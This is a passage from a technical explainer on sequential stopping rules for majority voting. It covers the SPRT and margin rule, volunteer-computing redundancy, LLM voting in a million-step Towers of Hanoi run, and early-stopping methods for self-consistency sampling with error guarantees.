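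Under this rule, a long poll is as reliable as a short one. An answer that wins 9–6 is right 92.7% of the time, the same as one that wins 3–0. Curtailment's 6–0 results are far more reliable than its 6–5 results, so it collects more votes than it needs on easy polls and stops too soon on close ones.

### The price of a cap

Most users have to limit the length of a poll. Suppose the user caps it at 11 votes and accepts whichever answer is ahead. The 9.9% of polls still open at that point all have a lead of one, and the leading answer is right in 70% of them. The cap reduces the average number of votes only from 6.41 to 5.87, but it lowers overall accuracy by more than two percentage points to 90.5%, below the accuracy of a full vote of 11.

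In *Self-Adapting Reliability in Distributed Software Systems* (2015), Brun, Bang and colleagues had not fully studied such limits but expected them to have little effect, because a limit affects only the rare polls that run long. This is right for a loose cap, and in the example a cap of 21 votes lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. The reasoning does not apply to a cap of 11, because polls that reach 11 votes are not rare.

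### Choosing k by cost

The last column of the table adds the average number of votes to 100 times the error rate, counting a wrong answer as equivalent to 100 votes. The total is lowest at k = 4, compared with 18.8 for the full vote of 11 and about 16 for the curtailed vote. A margin of 4 remains best if a wrong answer counts as anywhere between about 73 and 152 votes. The best margin grows slowly as errors become more serious, because each extra vote of lead multiplies the error rate by roughly 3/7. If a wrong answer counted as 10,000 votes, the best margin would still be only 10.

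Whether to keep voting depends on what several more votes could do together. When one answer leads, a single further vote can at most produce a tie. It cannot put the other answer ahead, so taken alone it never improves the decision, and a user who looked only one vote ahead would always stop after the first. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 votes, a lead of three, which is wrong with probability 7.3%, carries an expected loss of 7.3 votes. Continuing until one side leads by four takes 2.9 more votes on average and reduces the expected loss to 3.3, a net gain. Continuing from four to five takes another 2.8 votes and reduces the expected loss by only 1.8, a net loss.

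*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) treats the general form of this problem. At every stage, the user can either stop and take one of several actions or make another observation. Wrong actions and additional observations both incur losses. The paper characterises the best policy under very general assumptions and gives an explicit solution for the case of two actions, random sampling and a constant loss per observation, which includes voting on a yes-or-no question.

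A second set of lecture notes from the same course, *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), shows why the solution is an SPRT. Let π be the user's current probability that "yes" is right. Answering "yes" now has an expected loss proportional to 1 − π, and answering "no" has one proportional to π. The lowest achievable expected loss from continuing is a concave function of π that lies above the loss from stopping at π = 0 and π = 1. It can therefore be the smallest of the three only on a single interval of π, and the user should stop when π leaves that interval. The interval stays the same as the poll goes on, because the votes already taken add the same amount to the loss whether or not the user stops, and the supply of new votes is unlimited. Since π depends on the votes only through the lead, the limits on the lead are also fixed.

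This version also works when the user already considers one answer more likely, because prior odds multiply the likelihood ratio. If "yes" has an 84.5% chance of being right before anyone votes, that is equivalent to a two-vote lead at p = 0.7. A user who would otherwise require a lead of four should then accept "yes" at a lead of two and "no" only at a lead of six.

### What the optimality theorem says

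The better-known result needs neither prior probabilities nor costs. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) compares an SPRT with any other test of the same two hypotheses, of fixed or variable length, on independent observations from one distribution. Among tests that wrongly reject each hypothesis no more often than the SPRT does, the SPRT has the smallest expected number of observations, whichever hypothesis is true.

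*The sequential probability ratio test* calls the theorem unexpectedly strong because it rules out a trade-off in which another test saves observations when "yes" is true by using more when "no" is true. In the running example, any rule that is right at least 92.7% of the time on both "yes" questions and "no" questions must take at least 6.41 votes on average on each kind.

*Proof of optimality of the SPRT* uses the Bayesian version of the problem. For any SPRT, there is a prior and a set of losses for votes and errors under which no other rule has a lower expected loss. Another rule with no more errors of either kind therefore cannot use fewer votes on average for both kinds of question, because its expected loss would be lower. To exclude a rule that uses fewer votes for only one kind, the proof chooses priors ever closer to certainty that the question is of that kind, so the other kind's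 contribution to the expected loss approaches zero.

The theorem concerns the average length of a poll, and the longest possible poll is shorter with a fixed vote. The theorem also requires p to equal the accuracy the user assumed when setting up the two hypotheses.

### How fast errors fall

For demanding targets, the gap between the two ways of voting widens. In a fixed vote of N predictors, most wrong majorities come from nearly even splits. Each sequence of votes with an even split has probability (p(1 − p))ᴺᐟ², and there are almost 2ᴺ of them, so the error shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ᴺ. The rate of decay per vote, known as the error exponent, is

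−ln(2√(p(1 − p))), or 0.087 at p = 0.7.

Under the margin rule the error is close to ρᵏ, and reaching it takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. The exponent per average vote is therefore

(2p − 1) · ln(p/(1 − p)), or 0.339 at p = 0.7.

The ratio of the two is 3.89. It tends to 4 as p approaches one half and to 2 as p approaches one.

The factor of four comes from where the threshold is set. If a user with a fixed number of votes answers "yes" only when close to 70% of them are "yes", false "yes" answers become extremely rare, but the user often misses a true "yes". A majority rule treats both errors alike by putting the threshold at 50%, halfway between the 30% and 70% expected under the two hypotheses. When p is near one half, the exponent grows with the square of the distance to the threshold, so half the distance gives a quarter of the exponent. *On Error Exponents of Almost-Fixed-Length Channel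 Codes and Hypothesis Tests* (2020) states the general result that a fixed-length test can reach the maximum exponent for one type of error only if the probability of the other stays fixed, while a sequential test reaches both maxima at once.

Polls of ordinary size are far from these limits. Stopping at a lead of four gives 96.7% accuracy with an average of 9.35 predictors, and a fixed vote needs 19, about twice as many, to match it. For an error rate of at most one in 20 million, stopping at a lead of 20 takes an average of 50 predictors, and a fixed vote needs 163, about 3.3 times as many.

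A user can get most of this gain without waiting for votes one by one. *Reliability of Sequential Hypothesis Testing Can Be Achieved by an Almost-Fixed-Length Test* (2016) concerns tests that take a set number of observations nearly every time and take more only in rare, unclear cases. According to its title, such tests can match the error exponents of fully sequential ones.

### A wrong guess about accuracy

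Once the user has fixed k, the margin rule never refers to p again. That makes it easy to run on predictors of unknown quality, but the accuracy it delivers still depends on p. Suppose a user believes that p = 0.7 and chooses either a lead of four or a fixed vote of 19, which would then be equally accurate:

| True p | Accuracy at a lead of 4 | Votes on average | Accuracy of a fixed vote of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
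| 0.5 | 0.500 | 16.0 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.835 | 13.4 | 0.814 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 9.3 | 0.967 |
| 0.8 | 0.996 | 6.6 | 0.998 |

Less accurate predictors disagree more, so they take more votes to reach the set lead. The extra votes recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. To restore 95% accuracy at p = 0.6, the user would need a lead of eight, which takes 37 votes on average.

Brun and colleagues go further in their 2015 paper and call the estimate of p irrelevant. They simulated the rule on machines that were right 70% of the time, with p assumed to be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and found the same relation between the number of votes and reliability each time. The formulas predict this, because a wrong guess only moves the user to a different point on the same curve, though that point may be a poor choice. A user who wants 95% accuracy from these machines but guesses 0.8 will settle for a lead of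 three and get 92.7%. If the guess is 0.6, the user will require a lead of eight and use 20 votes per question, when nine would have been enough.

The same paper reports that reliability stayed nearly constant while the quality of the machines drifted between 0.75 and 0.95. Reliability could change little over that range, because a lead of four gives 98.8% accuracy at 0.75 and practically 100% at 0.95. Between 0.6 and 0.7, the same lead would have given accuracies from about 84% to 97%.

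If the assumed p is wrong, scores of 106–100 and 6–0 are also no longer equally strong evidence for the leading answer. Predictors with an accuracy of 0.7 would almost never split 106–100, so that score is evidence that p is close to 0.5. If p is 0.51, an answer that leads by six is right only 56% of the time.

### Volunteer computing

A server that hands out work to volunteers' machines cannot tell which of them are faulty or dishonest, so it usually gives each task to several machines and compares the results. Brun and colleagues compared three ways to do this in 2011. Traditional redundancy sends out a fixed odd number of copies and takes the majority answer. Progressive redundancy is curtailment with copies sent out in waves. Their own method, iterative redundancy, sends out waves of copies until one answer leads by a set margin. If the required lead is four and the first four results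 split 3–1, the lead is two, so the server sends out two more copies.

When each copy is right 70% of the time and the target accuracy is about 97%, a vote with a fixed total needs 19 copies per task. Curtailment, which stops the vote once the majority is decided, reduces this to 14.2 on average. Giving up the fixed total and stopping at a set margin reduces it to 9.4.

Two sets of experiments agree with these figures. The first simulated at least a million tasks on 10,000 machines. Over the range of machine reliabilities tested, iterative redundancy was at least 1.6 times as efficient as a fixed vote, and up to 2.8 times at a reliability of about 0.86. The second ran BOINC, the software behind projects such as SETI@home, on 200 computers of PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. The computers checked possible solutions to logic problems with 22 true-or-false variables, each problem divided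 into 140 tasks. The experimenters made the computers return a wrong result 30% of the time. Some machines also failed on their own, and the measured costs and error rates implied a true reliability between 0.64 and 0.67. The three methods ranked as predicted.

Saving votes this way increases latency. In the simulations, a task took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long under iterative redundancy as under a fixed vote, and there is no upper limit on the number of waves. As with curtailment, sending copies in waves rather than one at a time shortens the wait without adding any votes. In the running example with k = 3, it cuts the expected latency from 6.41 rounds to 2.70. Brun and colleagues argue that the delay matters little for volunteer projects, which have far more tasks than machines. A machine can work on another task in the meantime, so the whole computation finishes sooner. This doesn't help someone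 who is waiting for one particular answer.

The 2015 paper claims that the method is optimal, but its argument differs from Wald and Wolfowitz's. Polling stops as soon as confidence in the leading result reaches the target, so any shorter poll would leave that task below the target. This excludes rules that stop earlier on the same votes, but not a rule that falls short on some tasks, exceeds the target on others and meets it on average. The 1948 theorem covers such rules too. Both arguments hold only if failures are independent. Brun and colleagues assume that whether a machine fails depends on the machine and not on the task, and they give each copy to a machine chosen at random, so p is the same for every vote. Machines that fail may all return the same wrong result, and must do so when only two answers are possible.

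### A million moves without an error

A long chain of dependent steps needs a far lower error rate at each step than a single question does. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied the margin rule to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move ruins it.

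Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate call of a language model. The call receives the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and has to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER collects answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. If s steps must all succeed with probability t, each step may fail with probability of about −ln(t)/s, and solving the accuracy formula for k gives

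k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For t = 95% and 1,048,575 moves, each move can fail at most about once in 20 million times. At p = 0.7, a predictor would need a lead of 20 and about 50 votes per move, or 52 million calls in total. A lead of eight is enough at p = 0.9, and a lead of three if the predictor errs on no more than about 0.36% of calls. For a predictor that errs once in a thousand calls, making the task a thousand times longer adds only about one vote to the required lead.

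*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that a chain of n steps stays reliable under fixed voting if each step gets a number of votes proportional to the logarithm of n. For p = 0.7 and the target above, its bound is 211 votes per step. The number of votes under the sequential rule also grows with the logarithm of n, but with a smaller constant factor.

This arithmetic depends on splitting the task into single moves. If one call had to produce m moves, it would get them all right with probability pᵐ, and two calls would rarely agree on every move. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost then grows exponentially with m.

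They used the same formulas to choose the model, estimating each candidate's error rate on a sample of moves and multiplying its price per call by the expected number of calls. Among the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost, although gpt-4.1-nano cost less per call and o3-mini made fewer mistakes. The estimate gave k = 3. They ran at least three calls in parallel for each move, so most moves took a single round. The whole run therefore took more than three million calls, and it finished without an error.

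The Hanoi run tested execution rather than planning, because the prompt contained a complete procedure. The model was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise unless it was the last disk moved, in which case it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. Meyerson and colleagues separated the two abilities deliberately. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also let the model divide up the problem and used voting to choose among the divisions. That version solved every five-digit multiplication and 95% of six-digit ones. The Hanoi run also doesn't show that the exact margin rule was needed. The same votes would have given a perfect solution under a weaker rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes, which is curtailment with an ensemble of five.

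One of the million moves, step 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had erred independently on 0.36% of calls at every step, the chance of a vote this long anywhere in the run would have been less than one in a billion. This step was much harder for the model than the others, for no apparent reason. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Those answers agreed on the move but not on the position after it. Because votes had to match exactly, they counted as two separate candidates, and the right answer eventually led both by the set margin.

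To reduce such shared errors, MAKER discards any answer that is in the wrong format or reaches 750 tokens. Long answers tended to come from confused, circular reasoning. The error rate was around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones. So few answers were that long that removing them barely changed the average error rate, but the filter did reduce shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. This happened on many more moves when a lenient program repaired badly formatted answers and let long ones through, and on fewer when MAKER rejected them. If a share v of answers passes the filter, the number of calls rises by a factor of 1/v.

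The filter could not have fixed a step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer. On such a step p is below one half, and a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *LEAD* (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where its baseline used the same rule with a lead of three. On the hard steps the model kept choosing the same wrong move, and allowing more votes did not help.

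## Votes with many possible answers and unknown accuracy

The margin rule's formulas assume two possible answers and a known accuracy. A language model can return dozens of different answers to the same mathematics problem, and the user rarely knows how often the model is right. Without an answer key, repeated sampling can only identify the mode, the answer the model gives most often. Stopping rules for such questions are therefore designed to find the mode in as few samples as possible, and they return a wrong answer with high confidence when the mode is wrong.

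### How the gap sets the cost

An answer's share is the probability that a single sample returns it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest shares, so that p₁ − p₂ is the gap between the mode and its closest rival. If the user looks only at votes for these two answers, the earlier formulas still apply. An answer that leads by k votes is the mode with odds of (p₁/p₂)ᵏ, which gives a probability of

P = 1/(1 + (p₂/p₁)ᵏ).

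Each sample changes the mode's lead by p₁ − p₂ on average, so reaching a lead of k takes about k(2P − 1)/(p₁ − p₂) samples.

Suppose the user wants to find the mode 95% of the time. With shares of 0.7 and 0.1, a lead of two is enough and takes about 3 samples. With shares of 0.4 and 0.3, the user needs a lead of 11 and about 100 samples. If the user stopped at a lead of two on that question, they would find the mode only 64% of the time.

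In the running example, the second most common answer has a share of 0.3 because all the wrong votes on a yes-or-no question go to the same answer. Reaching the 95% target then takes a lead of four and an average of 9.3 votes. A predictor with the same accuracy needs far fewer votes if its mistakes scatter over many answers. With scattered mistakes, a vote can also succeed when p is below one half, since a right answer with a share of 0.4 is the most common answer as long as every wrong answer has a smaller share.

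The approximation leaves out the less common answers. If three wrong answers each have a share of 0.1, any of them may take an early lead, and stopping at a lead of two finds the mode about 96% of the time, not the 98% the approximation gives. A more serious problem is that the user doesn't know the shares, so can't tell whether a question needs a lead of two or 11.

### Self-consistency and the Beta rule

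Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids the problem by fixing the number of samples. The user has a language model write, say, 16 separate solutions to a question and takes the most frequent final answer. The method made language models noticeably more accurate at mathematics, but it uses as many samples on an easy question as on a hard one.

In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues proposed Adaptive-Consistency, which draws one solution at a time and stops when the leading answer is probably the mode. The common version of their rule uses only the votes for the two leading answers. It assumes that every division of probability between the two was equally likely beforehand, which is the assumption behind the Pólya urn, applied here to an endless supply of votes. After a votes for the leader and b for the runner-up, the leader's true frequency then follows a Beta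 distribution, and the probability that the leader is the more common of the two is

Σ C(a + b + 1, i) / 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺¹, summed over i from 0 to a.

At a threshold of 95%, sampling stops at 4–0 (96.9%), 6–1 (96.5%) or 8–2 (96.7%). The required lead grows with the number of votes, because a close score after many votes is evidence that the two shares are close. A score of 6–0 gives 99.2% and 106–100 only 66%, whereas the margin rule with a known p gives both the same probability because the lead is six in each case.

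*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) tested the Beta rule on five reasoning benchmarks, using two open models with 7 billion parameters and a cap of 16 samples. The rule drew 8.6 samples on average and scored 72.6%, compared with 73.0% for the full vote of 16. It averaged 5.0 samples on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 12.4 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA.

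The 95% is an average over all the shares that the rule allows for, and it doesn't hold on every question. With shares of 0.4 and 0.3, an answer that leads 4–0 is the mode only 76% of the time. Even the average can be wrong if the rule's assumption about the shares is wrong. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, simulated a question with eight possible answers, where the two most common had shares of 0.5 and 0.2. At a threshold of 70%, the rule always stopped after the first sample and found the mode in 50.4% of runs. At 95%, it found the mode in 99.5% of runs but drew an average of 24.6 samples, twice as many as the target required.

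### Waiting for identical answers

Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (ESC), proposed by Yiwei Li and colleagues in 2024, needs no probabilities. It draws answers in windows of w and stops when all the answers in a window agree. If the windows are independent and there is no cap, the first unanimous window shows the mode with probability p₁ʷ/(p₁ʷ + p₂ʷ), counting only the two leading answers. Stopping at a lead of w votes gives the same probability, but ESC takes more votes because it discards every window that isn't unanimous. In the running example, a window of four and a lead of four both give 96.7% accuracy, but the window takes 16.1 votes on average and the lead takes 9.3. With shares of 0.4 and 0.3, the window would take about 120 votes and the lead 21.

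Most questions are easier than that, and a cap limits the waste on the rest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, tested several stopping rules on the same stored answers, 16 for each of 80 questions from GSM8K and 80 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. With a window of three, sampling stopped after an average of 4.3 answers on GSM8K and 6.0 on MATH, with the same accuracy as using all 16 (88.8% and 73.8%). A window of two reduced accuracy on MATH to 70.0%.

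In the experiments by Aghazadeh and colleagues, a window of four reduced the average from 16 samples to 9.1. On GPQA, a window of eight used 15.2 of the 16 samples but scored 48.0%, two points below the full vote. No other answer can outvote eight identical ones out of 16, so stopping early cannot have caused this loss. A different sample or a different way of breaking ties may explain it. This matters for judging every early-stopping rule they tested. The Beta rule lost almost as much on GPQA, but at most 0.1 points on the other four benchmarks.

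### Weighting votes by confidence

A language model's output carries more information than the final answer. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, for instance, give a rough measure of its confidence in each solution. Confidence-Guided Early Stopping (CGES), the method that Aghazadeh and colleagues propose, combines such measures with the votes. For each candidate answer A, it multiplies one factor per sample:

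score(A) = ∏ c, over samples that gave A, × ∏ (1 − c)/(K − 1), over samples that gave another answer.

Here c is the confidence of each sample, between 0 and 1, and K is the number of candidate answers. The method then rescales the scores to add up to one and stops sampling when the highest score reaches a threshold γ.

If every sample on a yes-or-no question has a confidence of 0.7, CGES becomes the margin rule. With unequal confidences, one vote at 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9 and outweighs five votes at 0.6, which together multiply them by 7.6. An answer with fewer but more confident votes can therefore win. In one example in the paper, majority voting returned 28, while CGES returned the correct answer, 29.

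If c is exactly the probability that the sample is right, and all wrong answers are equally likely, the scores are true probabilities and the answer is wrong with probability at most 1 − γ. Real confidence scores are less accurate, but Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that CGES still settles on the right answer eventually under a weaker condition. Each vote has the weight ln(c(K − 1)/(1 − c)), and the right answer must collect more weight per sample, on average, than any wrong answer. This condition does not guarantee an error rate of at most 1 − γ. If some wrong answer collects more weight on average, the right answer's score tends to zero as the number of samples grows.

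With the confidence measure that required the fewest calls, CGES cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 and was 0.4 points less accurate than the full vote. Nearly all of that loss came from GPQA, where CGES scored 2.1 points lower and still averaged 12.4 calls. The confidence measures hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones on GPQA. Overall, CGES made two fewer calls than the Beta rule, which doesn't use confidences and was about as accurate.

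These savings are somewhat optimistic, because Aghazadeh and colleagues set γ separately for each benchmark, to the lowest value that brought accuracy within 0.2 points of the full vote, whereas a user has to choose γ before seeing the accuracy. The results also depend on the confidence measure. Using a separate model trained to grade mathematical steps reduced the number of calls on GSM8K to 1.25 and raised accuracy by 0.7 points, but it lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

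Aghazadeh and colleagues also report that CGES cuts the time per question from 46.4 to 23.8 seconds. The 46.4 seconds is for a full vote whose 16 calls run one after another. If those calls ran in parallel, the full vote would finish before CGES.

### Learning from earlier questions

A user who has sampled the same model on similar questions knows roughly how its answers are distributed. For example, the leading answer may typically have a share of 0.9 on one kind of question and 0.4 on another. Huang, Ma and Zhou use this knowledge to calculate how sure the user can be of the answer currently in the lead.

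Suppose first that the user knows the shares but not which answer has which. Every way of matching the observed answers to the shares has some probability of producing the observed counts. The probability that the leader is the mode is the sum over the matchings that give it the largest share, divided by the sum over all matchings. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a count of 3–1, for example, the matchings give

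- 0.5³ × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.0625 if the leader has the share 0.5,
- 0.3³ × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.0189 if it has the share 0.3,
- 0.2³ × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.0064 if it has the share 0.2.

The leader is the mode with probability 0.0625/0.0878, or 71%. This calculation gives the margin rule when there are two possible answers, but the number of matchings grows like K factorial when there are many. Huang and colleagues prove that the user can keep just three counts (the leader, the runner-up and everything else) and need no more samples than with the full calculation as the permitted error approaches zero. On their simulated question with eight answers, this version reached 96.4% with 12.4 samples at the 95% target.

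In practice the user has to learn the shares. Huang and colleagues collected the answer frequencies from 70% of the questions in each dataset and treated each of these patterns as equally likely for a new question. For the other questions, they drew samples from stored answers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, with a target of 95%, the rule needed 4.6 samples from LLaMA-3.1-405B, compared with 7.6 for the Beta rule, but its accuracy was lower, at 88.6% compared with 90.4%.

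For two other models, the learned rule stopped after one sample on every question. Their first answer was the mode at least 95% of the time on average, so one sample met the target. Raising the target to 99% brought the number of samples back up to between five and seven. A limit on the average disagreement rate of a random forest has the same weakness as this average target.

Learned patterns can also be hard to tell apart. If the leader's share is 0.51 and the runner-up's 0.10 in one pattern, but 0.49 and 0.48 in another, a rule that counts only the leader's votes needs very many votes to distinguish them. Counting the runner-up's votes as well avoids this. For a kind of question with no history, the user has to return to a rule such as the Beta rule.

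### Why repeated checking inflates the error

None of these rules limits the error on each question when the shares are unknown. A standard statistical test seems to limit this error only if the user applies it once, after a number of votes fixed in advance.

Suppose two answers are equally common, so that neither is the mode. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the user declares a winner if chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven no more than 5% of the time. After 20 votes this requires a score of at least 15–5, and the probability of a false winner is 4.1%. If the user instead tests after every vote and stops at the first positive result, the poll can also end at 6–0, 8–1, 10–2, 12–3 or 13–4. The probability of a false winner within 20 votes rises to 10.7%, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. Without a cap on the number of votes, a false winner is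 certain eventually, because the lead required by the test grows roughly as the square root of the number of votes, and a random lead eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of that square root.

An anytime-valid rule limits the total probability of declaring a false winner across all checks, so the user can check the tally after every vote and stop when the evidence is strong enough.

### Betting on the leader

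In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a rule as a series of bets. Let δ be the permitted error and K the number of possible answers. The version that uses only votes works as follows.

1. For every ordered pair of answers A and B, open an account with a balance of 1. It will bet that A is more common than B.
2. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1. At each vote, the account stakes that fraction of its balance. A vote for A multiplies the balance by 1 + λ, a vote for B multiplies it by 1 − λ, and any other vote leaves it unchanged.
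3. After a votes for A and b for B, the balance is (1 + λ)ᵃ(1 − λ)ᵇ. Since the best λ depends on the unknown shares, divide the initial stake among several values and add up the balances.
4. Stop when the current leader's account against every other answer has reached (K − 1)/δ, and return the leader.

If A is no more common than B, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so a gambler who starts with 1 never has an expected balance above 1. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, because otherwise a gambler who quit on reaching 20 would have an expected balance above 1. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the gambler checks the balance. A wrong answer can win only if its account against the true mode reaches (K − 1)/δ, which has probability at most δ/(K − 1). There are K − 1 wrong answers, so the probability that any of them wins is at most δ.

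With two possible answers and δ = 5%, the balance must reach 20. At λ = 0.4, nine votes for the same answer are enough. Each vote for the rival multiplies the balance by 0.6, so the leader needs one or two more votes to make up for it.

### Certificates for the mode

The rule PPR-1v1, from *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (2021), requires no choice of λ. It amounts to spreading the stake evenly over all fractions from −1 to 1, where a negative fraction is a bet on the rival. The balance is then

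2ᵃ⁺ᵇ · a! · b! / (a + b + 1)!

With two possible answers and an error limit of 5%, polling stops at 8–0 or 11–1, while the Beta rule at 95% stops at 4–0 or 6–1. With ten possible answers, the balance has to reach 180, which takes 12 matching votes, so a longer list of answers adds few votes. The "1v1" in PPR-1v1 means that the rule compares the leader with each rival separately. The paper proves that, for many common confidence bounds, this never stops later than comparing the leader with all the other answers combined. It also proves that, as the error limit δ approaches zero, PPR-1v1 needs as few votes as any rule with the same guarantee.

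PPR-1v1 requires the number of possible answers, which is unknown for an open-ended question because any new sample may contain a new answer. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) handles this by grouping answers. Its Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC) places one bet on the leader against the runner-up and another on the leader against all the remaining answers together. MMC fixes the leader and runner-up before each vote, so that the vote cannot influence the bet placed on it. Sampling stops when the balances of both bets reach 1/δ.

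The second bet requires the leader to get more votes than all the rare answers combined, which is more than it needs to be the mode. If the mode has a share of 0.3, the runner-up 0.1, and sixty rare answers share the other 0.6, the mode is far ahead of any single rival but has only half the combined share of the rare answers. The vote then almost never produces a certificate.

MMC's savings on MATH-500 were modest. With a cap of 100 samples and an error limit of 10%, it drew 74.9 samples on average from a model with 7 billion parameters and matched the 62.2% accuracy of the full 100. Relaxing the limit to 40% lowered the average only to 73.1. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan saved more by training the model on the test questions, without the right answers, so that its samples agreed more clearly on an answer. The average then fell to 67.2 samples, and the accuracy of the full vote rose to 85.6%.

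Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, test the leader only against individual rivals and treat unseen answers separately. The user names a target answer before sampling, for example from an earlier batch. CITE certifies it as the mode when two conditions hold. The first is that the target's bet against the current runner-up has reached 3/δ. The second is that a lower bound on the target's share exceeds an upper bound U on the share of any answer that has not yet appeared. After t samples, U is the smallest u for which

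(1 − u)ᵗ / u ≤ δ/3.

The numerator is the chance that an answer with share u does not appear in t samples. Dividing by u accounts for the number of answers that could be missing, since at most 1/u answers can have a share of u or more. With δ = 5%, U is about 24% after 20 samples and 6.6% after 100. The number of samples CITE needs depends on the gap and on the target's share, but not on how many answers are possible.

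In a simulation with many uncommon answers, CITE certified the mode in 93% of runs with a cap of 512 samples and stopped after 234 on average. MMC certified it in at most 0.2% of runs, even with a cap of 2,048. On a set of emergency-room decisions, where the model Qwen3-30B nearly always gave the same answer when resampled, CITE certified the mode in at least 98% of cases after about 12 samples.

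CITE's guarantee holds only if the target answer is chosen independently of the votes. A user who names the leading answer after seeing votes has in effect tested several answers and picked the most favourable. Ota and colleagues leave open whether correcting for this would make the rule depend on the number of answers.

### Refusing to answer

The rules above may not produce a certificate within the budget. They then either return the leading answer without a guarantee or keep sampling. BARS (Budget-Aware Refusal Sampling), by Liu, Li and colleagues, adds the option of declining to answer.

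BARS first estimates the gap and its margin of error. If the gap is clearly above a set minimum, such as 0.1, BARS calculates how many identical answers in a row to wait for, stops when they come, and returns the answer with the most votes overall. If the gap is still unclear after a set number of samples, BARS checks whether the remaining budget of N samples could be enough to decide the vote. It uses all N samples if (K − 1) · exp(−Nd²/2) is below the permitted error, where K is the number of answers and d is a cautious estimate of the gap. Otherwise, it refuses to answer.

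The rule has a certified setting, which uses an anytime-valid margin of error, and a practical setting, which uses a margin of two standard errors. The practical setting applies its margin after every sample, although the margin is valid only for a single check, and this inflates the error rate. In simulations with a gap of 0.05 and a permitted error of 5%, the practical setting answered 18% of the time, and 31% of those answers were not the mode. At gaps of 0.2 and above, its error stayed below 1%.

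Liu and colleagues used the practical setting on their stored answers from GSM8K and MATH:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 65 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Accuracy on the answered questions | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of the full vote on all 80 | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Refused questions that the full vote had right | 10 of 15 | 26 of 40 |
| Samples per question, of 16 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

BARS had higher accuracy only because it refused harder questions. On the questions it answered, the full vote was right just as often. The full vote still got about two-thirds of the refused questions right. Refusal is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, or if someone else can take over the question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 80 questions per set, the difference in accuracy could also be due to chance.

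### What the guarantee costs

A user who knows the shares only has to rule out that the two leading answers have swapped places, while a user who doesn't must also rule out a tie between them. If the true shares are 0.4 and 0.3, swapping them changes each by 0.1, but a tie at 0.35 changes each by only 0.05. Ruling out a possibility half as far from the truth takes about four times as many votes, which is also why a fixed majority vote needs more votes than the margin rule.

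For any rule that keeps the error within δ whatever the shares are, the proof by Huang and colleagues implies that the average number of samples is at least

(1 − 2δ) · ln((1 − δ)/δ) / [p₁ ln(2p₁/(p₁ + p₂)) + p₂ ln(2p₂/(p₁ + p₂))].

At δ = 5%, this minimum compares with the margin rule as follows:

| Two largest shares | Samples with known shares | Least possible with unknown shares |
|---|---|---|
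| 0.7 and 0.1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 9.3 | 32 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 101 | 370 |

In the running example, a user who wants a guarantee without knowing p therefore needs at least 32 votes on average, nearly three times the size of the ensemble.

Existing rules need more samples than the minimum, and BARS needs many more. In its certified setting, BARS requires about 200 samples to establish a gap of 0.8 and about 2,000 for a gap of 0.4, while its practical setting stops after 14 and 39, respectively. Most of the extra samples are needed because Liu and colleagues use a loose margin of error, although they attribute the increase to the guarantee itself and put it at two to three orders of magnitude. For a gap of 0.4 with four possible answers, Huang and colleagues measured an average of 72 samples under a version of CITE, which also has a guarantee.

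The guarantee also adds little accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. On the stored answers from GSM8K, MMC drew an average of 15.8 of the 16 samples and ESC with a window of three drew 4.3, and both reached 88.8% accuracy. The difference in samples is probably exaggerated, since MMC's formulas allow it to stop after eight or nine identical answers at the 5% level, and many of these questions should have produced that many. Even nine samples would be about twice as many as ESC used. The guarantee is worth the extra samples when a user needs a known limit on the error for each question, as in the triage decisions that Ota and colleagues have in mind.

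### Learning more from each sample

When the gap is small, the minimum number of samples is close to

2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² · ln(1/δ).

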